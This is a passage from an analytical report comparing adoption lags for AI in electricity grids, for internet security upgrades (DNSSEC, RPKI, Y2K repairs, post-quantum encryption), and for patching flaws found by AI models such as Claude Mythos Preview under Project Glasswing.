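In the table, the AI closest to the equipment is usually a small predictive model. Large language models appear mainly at the top, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. Better language models could therefore reach a utility's offices quickly but have little effect on its controllers. The table mixes established and potential uses, so it does not measure adoption.

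Some automatic control is developing on the customer's side of the grid connection. Emerald AI makes software that lets a data centre reduce its electricity use when the grid is short of power. The utility sends a request, and the software works out how to meet it by adjusting computing work, cooling, batteries or backup generators. The company told Utility Dive that the two sides agree limits in advance and that the utility keeps full authority over its own network. The grid operator may still come to depend on the AI system's response, even though the system does not run the grid.

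### Guidance and binding rules

In voluntary guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partners recommend that operators first consider whether an established technology would do the job. If operators choose AI, the guidance recommends limiting active control of equipment without a person in the loop, logging the system's inputs and outputs, and sending data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent route back in. Its firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

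An operator's own capability threshold can be demanding. In an invented example in the guidance, a company wants AI that predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, rarely raises false alarms and helps to reduce downtime by 25 per cent. A research team could announce that AI can predict generator failures long before any product met those conditions, so the capability date depends on the threshold, as it did for electric motors.

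The guidance also points to missing standards. Existing international standards for AI mostly concern office computing, and AI systems may not meet the safety certification that industrial equipment requires. An operator that wants AI to control a process may therefore have no accepted test for the AI to pass.

NERC has examined AI in real-time grid operations in a non-binding white paper, according to the American Public Power Association. Its existing security standards, which are binding, may be hard to meet if a company updates its AI models often or runs them with little human oversight, according to Mondaq. Each update could require another round of checks, which would strengthen the case for waiting in Tewari's model.

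State regulators had hardly begun to address utilities' use of AI by late 2026. According to Mondaq, as of August no state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination. On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The commission will use the reports to consider what rules it needs. Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked for a similar review in October.

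### Adoption that official dates may miss

These inquiries began because utilities were already using AI and regulators did not know how much. New York's commission said that the extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear" and warned of a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The Connecticut petition cites statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). Attorney General William Tong said that adoption was "rapidly outpacing our ability to understand and control for risk" (WSHU, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*).

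This is stronger evidence that oversight lags behind adoption than that adoption is fast, because a regulator that has never asked utilities which AI systems they use will be uncertain even if they use few. New York's order also defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so it probably covers some forecasting software that utilities have run for years.

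AI can still enter a control system without anyone recording a deployment. CISA and its partners report that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. A utility that replaces a worn-out controller could acquire an AI feature it did not ask for. The agencies advise customers to make suppliers disclose these features and let the operator switch them off. Connecticut's petition also includes questions about outside suppliers.

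HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion article by the security analyst Anna Corsaro, argues that operators who grow used to an advisory tool's recommendations may gradually let it make the decisions in practice. The article offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible, and CISA and its partners also warn that staff may rely too much on AI and lose the skills to work without it. If an operator accepts every recommendation within seconds, the tool may be in control even though it is officially labelled "advisory".

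The、claim that "the grid has adopted AI" is too vague to forecast a date for. Under a broad definition, it was true before 2025, since utilities already used machine learning to forecast demand. If it means that AI systems switch equipment on the high-voltage network without a person's approval at half of grid operators, none of the deployments described here is close to meeting that definition.

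### Which delays buy safety

Some of the waiting produces information. A utility that runs an AI forecast beside its existing one for a year learns how often the AI forecast is wrong and whether it fails on the days that matter most. More staff or money cannot speed this up much, because a year contains only one winter peak and perhaps one severe storm. Simulation can supply some of the missing cases, and CISA and its partners recommend it, but a simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of. This kind of delay is probably justified where an AI system could cut off power to a hospital or damage a turbine.

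Other delays come from incentives. RMI's essay describes utilities that have access to better models for forecasting demand but do not act on them, a delay that makes nobody safer. The team that runs the forecast does not decide on investments, and regulators in many states do not tie the company's income to accuracy. Santee Cooper has a clearer incentive to forecast well, because it pays for emergency power when its forecast is wrong.

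The slow start for PMUs belongs mostly in this second group. A sensor that only sends data to a screen cannot trip a line, so installing one carried little risk. Bad data might have misled an operator, which justified introducing the displays carefully, but it hardly justified the eastern grid having so few connected sensors six years after a blackout they might have helped prevent.

Rate approval is harder to classify. It protects customers from paying for equipment they do not need, and the unused functions of many smart meters suggest that regulators had reason to be sceptical. But it can also delay a project that mainly benefits neighbouring companies, because the local commission weighs what its own customers will pay against what they will receive.

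Public money works best against delays that come from incentives. The Recovery Act helped utilities install sensors across the grid in about five years, after six years in which they had installed few, but it did not make operators ready to let those sensors trigger automatic control. A subsidy for AI in control rooms might similarly help utilities buy the software and connect the data quickly, but they could still need several winters of testing before they let it operate a switch.

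## Security upgrades before AI

Four earlier upgrades have a mixed record of adoption, even though most cyber defences are software or settings and, unlike grid sensors and smart meters, do not need crews to install them. Post-quantum encryption reached half of ordinary web traffic on one large network about three years after it became available there. Two schemes that protect the internet's naming and routing systems have been usable for about fifteen years but are still not fully deployed. The fourth upgrade, the Year 2000 repair, had a fixed deadline.

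### DNSSEC

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numeric address that computers use. In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false addresses in a *resolver*, the server that looks up names for users. A user would then reach the attacker's machine without any warning. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to DNS answers, so a resolver can detect false ones.

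The first DNSSEC standard appeared in 1997, according to APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), an essay by Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. To check a signature, a resolver follows a chain from the top of the domain name system, called the *root*, through a domain such as .com to the individual name. The root's operators signed it in 2010 (CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026)), so 2010 is a reasonable date for calling DNSSEC ready.

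By 2025, 36 per cent of internet users had resolvers that checked DNSSEC signatures, but only 7 per cent of domains had a complete chain of signatures, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). The first figure mostly reflects choices by internet providers and the second reflects choices by domain owners, and both have to act before a lookup is safe. In the third quarter of 2026, 9.9 per cent of queries were for signed names, but 0.57 per cent received a full check, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from the network company Cloudflare.

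Huston attributes the slow adoption of DNSSEC to economics. Domain owners pay to sign their names and resolver operators pay to check the signatures, but the benefit goes to users, whose browsers usually cannot tell whether anyone checked. Browsers therefore rely on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses, which makes a website prove its identity directly. TLS requires little cooperation from anyone other than the website, the browser and a company that issues certificates, and by 2024 it covered more than 97 per cent of web requests on one large platform. The owner of a site that already has TLS would notice little benefit from adding DNSSEC.

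Signing is also risky because a mistake can make a domain unreachable. Huston (2025), in *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, concludes that the operators of the most popular names worry more about such outages than about attacks. Some internet providers have stopped checking signatures.

Upkeep is another burden. When a domain owner replaces the main signing key, the registry above it has to update its own record at the right time. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026), by a manager at Huawei, points out that browser makers cannot do this work for the owner. The article tested 905 domains and found signatures on 25 per cent of those in financial services and 11 per cent of those in health care, though the author chose the sample. Registries for several country domains, including Switzerland's and Sweden's, have automated the updates. The registry for .com, which has 42 per cent of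 the world's domains, cannot do so until ICANN, the body that coordinates the naming system, approves. Lower costs alone may not be enough to spread DNSSEC. *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (Lewis, 2024) notes that free software and payments from registries have not made it worthwhile for most owners.

One part of DNSSEC updates automatically: the copy of the root's main key that resolvers need to check signatures. Resolvers that follow the standard procedure trust a new key after observing it for 30 days. The root's operators published a new key in the root in January 2025 and plan to switch to it on 11 October 2026. By March 2025, up to 90 per cent of the resolvers that report their keys had accepted it, and ICANN put the share above 95 per cent in July 2026.

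*Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) also reports a test that counted users instead of resolvers, with a very different result. Fewer than 20 per cent of users behind checking resolvers had one that demonstrably trusted the new key. Huston considered this improbable because the test depends on an ambiguous error message. The jump in reported acceptance right after the 30-day wait is better evidence that automatic updating worked. But these resolvers were already using DNSSEC, so the update was more like a phone company moving from 3G to 4G than a first adoption.

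### RPKI

The internet consists of separate networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. Networks have traditionally accepted these announcements without verifying them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a route to YouTube's addresses. Its upstream provider passed the announcement on, and YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours.

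Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which networks may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record. Engineers began work on RPKI in 2006, and the regional address registries began issuing certificates in 2011, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*.

IPv4 is the older and still dominant system for numbering internet addresses. The share of IPv4 addresses with a valid signed route was 42.7 per cent in September 2023, 47.9 per cent in 2024, 53.1 per cent in 2025 and 65.0 per cent in 2026, according to IPinfo, an internet data company. Counting routes instead of addresses gives 70 per cent, because some routes cover far more addresses than others. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) reports about 62 per cent of IPv4 routes in April 2026, based on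 a monitor run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A signed record has no effect unless other networks check it. Most large carriers, internet exchanges and cloud companies now do, according to the network software company Noction. Yet Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites research in which 36 per cent of networks did not check at all and only 12 per cent had full protection. IPinfo's data help to reconcile these findings. A valid route typically reaches 596 of IPinfo's observation points around the internet, but one that fails the check reaches only two. A false announcement usually has to pass through large networks to travel far, so their checks also protect many smaller networks that do not check.

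With these checks, an address holder can benefit from signing and no longer has to wait for every other network to act. It is less clear whether the checks sharply accelerated adoption. If coverage started near zero in 2011, it grew by an average of 3.6 percentage points a year until 2023 and by about five points a year over the next two years.

The jump of almost 12 points in the year to September 2026 came largely from China, where coverage rose from 3.7 to 83.0 per cent. Without China, the world share rose by 5.2 points, slightly less than the year before. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, traces the change to China's national registry, which began publishing records for the country's major internet providers in April. Separate decisions had left coverage low for fifteen years, and the registry raised it within months. The US Department of Defense could have a similar effect, since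 it holds 26 per cent of the world's unprotected addresses (IPinfo's *RPKI by Country* (2026)). Signing them all would raise the world share by about nine points.

Address holders who do not sign records for their routes still face little penalty, because a network that rejected every route without a record would cut off a large part of the internet. One engineer wrote on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, NANOG (2026), that more than 95 per cent of routes would need a record before a network could take that step.

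### The Year 2000 repair

In the 1950s and 1960s, programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. They expected owners to replace the software long before 2000, when a computer might read "00" as 1900 (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*). Programmers had always known how to store four digits, but organisations did most of the repairs between about 1995 and 1999. In February 1999, the Senate committee complained that company boards still saw the problem as purely technical.

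Y2K ultimately cost the United States about $100 billion, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. In finance, existing supervision helped drive the work. The Securities and Exchange Commission reminded companies that anti-fraud rules applied to what they said about their preparations, and took action against brokers who failed to report on theirs. In electric power, NERC, then an industry council, worked with the Department of Energy. Banks, telephone companies and power companies assessed each other's readiness, because none could operate for long without the others. In 1998 Congress limited the legal liability of companies that shared information in good faith.

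There is no adoption curve for Year 2000 repairs comparable with those for DNSSEC or RPKI. The committee observed that most information about compliance was out of date as soon as it appeared. The work was unfinished on 1 January 2000. Many organisations had used temporary patches or postponed repairs to less important systems, and some had set their computers' clocks back. The deadline made owners keep essential services running, but it didn't make them repair every system permanently.

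Very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the effort worked or was unnecessary. The sceptics' best evidence is that countries that started late and spent less also had few failures. Forecasts of failures in *embedded chips*, the small processors inside machines and industrial equipment, were also far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests suggested 0.001 per cent.

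The committee maintained that the spending was necessary. It argued that late starters had copied American tools and methods, that multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and that extra staff and manual operation had prevented some failures. Governments also reported fewer problems than the press did. Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to discuss their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). The committee was hardly neutral, since it had spent two years urging people to act.

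The Year 2000 fault in ordinary business software was real. Even after the repairs, Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies billed customers twice and a spy satellite system lost some of its capability. The case for the work on embedded chips is much weaker, so the fact that a power station ran normally at New Year does not prove that engineers had found and fixed thousands of dangerous chips in time. The Year 2000 work is good evidence that a fixed date can make organisations devote money and attention to a problem, but poor evidence of how quickly they can repair industrial equipment.

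### Post-quantum encryption

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the methods that most of the internet uses to agree on secret keys. No such machine is known to exist, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later if one is built. *Post-quantum encryption* uses mathematical problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, switched on post-quantum key exchange by default in October 2022. Use grew later, as browser updates added support (heise online's *Cloudflare Report*). The share of human web traffic protected this way on its network rose from 29 per cent at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) to 52 per cent in the Cloudflare review published that December. With bots included, the share rose from 32.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 57.3 per cent a year later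 (TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026)).

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, both series have a slope of about 1 a year. The slope was 0.21 for RPKI between 2023 and 2025 and 0.147 for electric motors in American factories.

Almost nobody whose traffic gained this protection had to choose it. Browser makers included the change in routine updates, and Cloudflare enabled it for every website on its network. If either the browser or the website does not support the new method, the connection can normally fall back on an older one. Early adopters therefore ran little risk of the outages that discouraged domain owners from using DNSSEC.

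These figures cover only part of the migration. They count requests between visitors and Cloudflare, while Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* separately tracks whether customers' own servers support the new method. The figures also measure only key exchange, but the digital signatures used in the certificates that prove a website's identity need replacing as well.

DNSSEC shows why signatures are harder to change than key exchange. A signature under one of the new NIST standards is 2,420 bytes (Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238*), while Huston recommends keeping DNS replies below about 1,210 bytes so that each fits in a single packet. Cloudflare helped bring post-quantum key exchange to half of its web traffic in three years, but it cannot complete this change alone. Its public resolver began checking the new signatures in September 2026,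 but full protection requires support at every link from the domain to the root (Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* (2026)).

A recent American executive order sets a migration deadline of 2030, and Cloudflare has moved its own target for full post-quantum security to 2029 because of advances in quantum computing (Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*). If post-quantum adoption in web key exchange followed its present curve, it would reach 95 per cent in early 2029, although several such extrapolations have failed before.

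Embedded devices and industrial equipment are unlikely to keep up, because many stay in service for decades and some will need new hardware. If a utility won approval today for a replacement programme as long as the smart-meter projects in Kentucky and New York, it would finish after 2030. An executive order binds federal agencies but does not by itself compel a private utility to act.

The quantum deadline is also less certain than the Year 2000 one. Nobody knows when a suitable computer will exist, and an attacker who had one might keep it secret. Huston argues that information that must stay secret for 20 years needs protection immediately, while the risk to secrets that matter for five years or less is remote. It could therefore make sense for a utility to protect its long-term network plans before its daily operating messages.

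### What set the pace

| Upgrade | Clock starts | Time to reach half | Who has to act | Gain from acting early | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | 2010, signed root | Not reached for users or domains by 2025 | Domain owners, registries and resolver operators | Small | None for adoption |
| RPKI | 2011, first certificates | About 14 years, for IPv4 addresses | Address holders and large networks | Large once big networks check | None |
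| Year 2000 repair | About 1995, main repair work | No comparable share | Owners of affected systems | Own systems keep working | 1 January 2000 |
| Post-quantum key exchange | October 2022, on by default at Cloudflare | About 3 years, for human web traffic at Cloudflare | Browser makers and network providers | Immediate where both ends support it | 2030 in the executive order |

The four cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters. Comparisons within a single technology are more informative. RPKI in China was the same technology before and after the national registry acted. A person had to turn on checking in DNSSEC resolvers, but the resolvers could then accept a new root key automatically. Both comparisons suggest that the number of separate decisions matters more than the difficulty of each one.

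RPKI gives an early adopter more protection than DNSSEC does, which probably helped it spread. Some of its lead may also come from needing fewer decisions, because a few registries and large organisations control huge blocks of addresses, while there are roughly 380 million domains.

A deadline works best when everyone knows the date and owners who miss it suffer the failure themselves. The Year 2000 repair met both conditions. It needed no central distribution, but it cost far more than a browser update, and owners postponed much of the less urgent work. A government can set a deadline by law, but it can also grant extensions, so organisations have less reason to believe the deadline will hold.

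Central distribution works only where someone already controls the software. A browser maker can update its users' browsers overnight, but a power company may have controllers from several manufacturers and may have to wait for a planned outage before changing them.

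## AI vulnerability discovery and the time it takes to patch

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic also used the model to search *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and whose *maintainers* are often volunteers. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws.

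### When the capability arrived

If AI only had to find serious flaws in well-tested software, the capability date was early March 2026 at the latest. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude had already found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source projects. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, also found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of these as high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025.

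The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on *cyber ranges*, which simulate attacks that take many steps. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from start to finish. If this harder test is the threshold, the capability date is April 2026, or slightly earlier, since Anthropic had the model before its partners did.

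The partners adopted it almost at once. After a month, most had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than ten thousand. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, but only about 200 had access.

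For those 200, the adoption lag for finding flaws was a matter of weeks. But a company that knows about a flaw is still exposed until it repairs it.

### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic calls each crash or suspected flaw that a model reports a *candidate*. In the full procedure, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges its severity and writes a report, which goes privately to the maintainers. They decide whether the flaw matters, change the code, check that the change breaks nothing else and release a new version, which users then have to install. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update.

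Anthropic published its first counts for these steps on 22 May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, repeats the main figures: 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 projects, with 97 flaws known to be patched. The table compares all the May figures from Anthropic (2026) with those for November.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
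|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| – of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Checking the candidates was the first bottleneck. By November the outside firms had reviewed only about 17 per cent of them, and Anthropic had not yet reported some of the confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity. It sent nearly two-thirds of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at their request. This gets reports out sooner, but maintainers then have to weed out the false alarms.

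Many maintainers were already overloaded, partly by the volume of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. In May, Anthropic said some had asked it to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches. The problem has probably worsened since then. Maintainers had acknowledged 91 per cent of the reports in May but only 71 per cent in November.

### How many flaws maintainers will repair

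The 97 patches in May covered 6 per cent of the disclosed flaws. Among flaws of high or critical severity, maintainers had patched 75 of 530, or 14 per cent. Neither figure is a final repair rate, because many of the reports were only weeks old at the time of the count, 45 days after the launch of Glasswing. If Anthropic had sent every report after the launch and maintainers took exactly 60 days to patch each flaw, the count would have been zero, even though they would eventually patch every flaw.

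Anthropic expected many more patches before the 90-day period ended. It also thought it had missed some, because maintainers do not always announce security fixes. But it acknowledged that the low number of patches reflected a real problem, since Anthropic was adding reports to a system that already had too many.

It also reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average is hard to reconcile with the 14 per cent unless most of the reports went out in May or it excludes flaws that maintainers had not yet patched. An average of completed repairs over-represents easy ones, so the typical flaw probably takes longer than two weeks.

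By 2 November, maintainers had known about all 1,596 flaws in the May count for more than five months. The dashboard does not show how many of these they had patched. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, they would cover only 39 per cent of them, and some patches were probably for later reports. The 39 per cent figure is a rough upper limit, because Anthropic may have missed patches and has since removed duplicate reports from its totals.

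The dashboard's total reached 421 patches in late August, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. That works out at a steady 20 to 25 patches a week both before and after August. The number of disclosed flaws grew by about 150 a week, so the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 in May to about 4,460 in November.

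At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the backlog, although they will reject some reports as false alarms or as too minor to fix. As with smart meters, the steady pace suggests a limit on capacity, in this case the maintainers' time. That would explain why finding more flaws has not led to faster repairs.

Mozilla did much better, finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150, while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla controls the code and the release schedule, so it did not have to persuade a volunteer at another project to act. However, the share of findings it fixed is unknown, because Anthropic's update does not give the number that Mozilla rejected or left for later.

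Companies that used a weaker model on their own code also patched vulnerabilities quickly. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans software and suggests fixes, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. Many Glasswing partners now also use Mythos Preview to write patches, which saves time, but someone who knows the software still has to check that each patch works and does no damage.

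### Installing the patches

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. Sometimes users can't install it yet. Most people get Linux from a *distribution* such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which packages the core developers' work. In mid-October 2026 the core developers fixed a serious flaw that Anthropic had reported. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions as vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

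Patches can take even longer to reach embedded devices. Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The library's developers have patched it, but device manufacturers have to build the new version into their own software before owners can install it.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which summarises an annual report on data breaches, found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations have the most reason to fix these flaws because attackers have already used them. The sample included more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

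Organisations did not complete most of the repairs, so the 43-day median presumably covers only those they did complete. If so, the typical flaw in the catalogue stayed open somewhere in the organisation for longer than 43 days.

The security company Qualys supplied some of Verizon's data. Its own analysis, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), counts instances of flaws and reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure, about the same as in earlier years. The gap between 9 and 43 days probably arises because a company can fix most of its machines within a week or two and then need another month to reach the last ones. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 per cent of instances were still open, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. About 9 per cent had no prospect of being closed with current methods.

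Abbasi attributes the setback to volume. The number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year, and organisations closed more of them than ever but still fell behind. Qualys sells tools for automated repair, so it has an interest in the article's conclusion that people cannot keep up by hand. But Verizon also found that the median organisation had 50 per cent more of these flaws to patch than in the previous year.

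Verizon's data end in November 2025, before Glasswing began, and the patching load has grown since. Hackaday reported that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September 2026, about ten times its normal monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October. Installation work grows more slowly than the number of fixes, because one update can contain hundreds of them. But a larger update can cause more problems, so a cautious company may test it for longer.

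Organisations can concentrate on the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. By mid-October, CISA had added 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities that year, while Microsoft had published more than 4,000. On 10 June, CISA (2026) changed its rules for federal civilian agencies to make them repair high-risk flaws quickly and let them postpone others. Agencies have three days to repair the most dangerous flaws. ExecutiveGov reported that they had 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines, which would be early December.

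The order doesn't cover private power companies, and many could not meet a three-day deadline for controllers that they can change only during a planned outage. Until then, they may have to reduce the risk in other ways, such as isolating the controllers from other networks.

### Doubts about Anthropic's figures

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was sceptical of the May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He accepted that Mythos Preview was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding the details and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws.

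His short post gives no test results to support that last claim. The results on the UK institute's ranges count against it, and so does the increase at Mozilla from 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6 to 271 found with Mythos Preview. The Mozilla counts are weaker evidence because the two searches may have differed in length and in how much of the code they covered.

Anthropic withholds details of the flaws it finds because publishing them before users have updated would help attackers. A ledger on its dashboard partly addresses the problem of trust. For each finding, the ledger lists a *hash*, a short code calculated from the full description. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the text has not changed, although this does not show that the flaw is real or serious.

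VulnCheck used the ledger to check Claude's severity ratings. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Anthropic's own reviews had also shown that Claude overstated severity. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, and agreed that 62 per cent were. If many of the unpatched flaws are less serious than Claude's ratings suggest, maintainers may be sensibly delaying some patches to do more urgent work.

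Anthropic's rate of true positives, 94 per cent in November, also needs careful reading because it includes real flaws that someone had already reported and others that maintainers do not intend to fix. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project. Of five findings from Mythos Preview, Stenberg's team confirmed one as a vulnerability, while three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. This is only one project, but it shows how much work a maintainer may have to do for each useful report.

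The totals did not match either. In June, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories while its ledger listed 27 fixed flaws. In late August, the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger listed 202. Garrity also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so those fixes could not be credited to Anthropic.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied to VulnCheck directly, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) answers some of the criticism. It defines a patched flaw as one whose patch arrived after Anthropic's report. It says that flaws' identifying numbers appear in the public lists only after the disclosure period ends, which would explain part of the mismatch. It also says that several totals fell in November because Anthropic found many duplicates among its reports.

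The dashboard at first covered only flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but since May it has added findings from other Claude models. It therefore can't show how many repairs Mythos Preview made possible.

### The defenders' head start

Anthropic designed Glasswing to make use of the months before attackers had comparable models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A lag of that length, counted from the launch on 7 April, would give attackers an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026.

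In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have such models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI may have had one sooner. According to Hackaday, one of its unreleased models found 2,300 candidate flaws in the core of Linux during a ten-day run in mid-October, and OpenAI reproduced 1,700 of them. Attackers gain little from a model that a company keeps to itself, so defenders' head start lasts until attackers can use one, either because a developer has published it or because its safeguards are weak. If Schneier is right that other models were already as good, defenders may have had hardly any head start.

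A single repair can fit within the institute's range. Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw on the day Glasswing began. If the maintainers took two weeks to patch it and an organisation took Verizon's median of 43 days to install the patch, the organisation would be safe from that flaw on 3 June. If the maintainers took the full 90 days, the date would be 18 August, between the early and late ends of the range. Neither calculation includes validation time, and the second assumes that the maintainers meet the 90-day limit, which many did not.

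About 4,460 disclosed flaws still had no known patch on 2 November, only days before even the seven-month estimate ran out. Thousands of other candidate flaws had yet to be checked. With no patches to install for these flaws, organisations that had prepared to patch quickly could only strengthen their other defences.

Releasing a patch also alerts attackers to the flaw, which leaves organisations little time to install it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre had observed most exploitation within two weeks of a patch or advice on the flaw, and some within 48 hours, according to iTnews' *Silverstripe patches critical flaws that let attackers take over CMS sites*. An organisation that needs 43 days to patch would often still be vulnerable when attacks begin. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant reported that exploits came on average seven days before the patch, a figure that includes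 flaws attackers found first.

These times cover only flaws that attackers exploited, which have been few compared with the number of patches. Attackers could exploit a larger share if attacks took less effort. A company that installs patches within days benefits from almost every flaw that AI finds and maintainers fix. A slower company may be in more danger for a time, because each new patch draws attention to a flaw the company has not yet fixed.

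### Gold Eagle

The United States government has tried to speed up these steps by coordinating them. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House announced the launch of the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon.

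Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. A team of government and industry engineers then decides which flaws are most urgent and works on fixes, an official told The Record (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Reports arrive through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has long handled such reports through its CERT Coordination Center.

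Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that security specialists interviewed a month after Gold Eagle's launch were divided over it. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, saw value in a body that validates findings and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she warned that the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Gold Eagle might then add to the time it takes to patch.

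Participation is also voluntary, and most researchers will probably still report flaws directly to the maintainers. Alex Stamos, a security executive, argued that private companies were already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead of giving the task to the Treasury. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have each launched their own coordination projects. A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract attackers.

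Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought worries about validation were out of date because organisations had become better at separating real flaws from false ones. He thought it would be more useful to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. That could help a water company that has no patch for a specialised controller but could protect it in another way. It would do less for an overworked volunteer who has to write the patch, unless Gold Eagle's engineers help write it.

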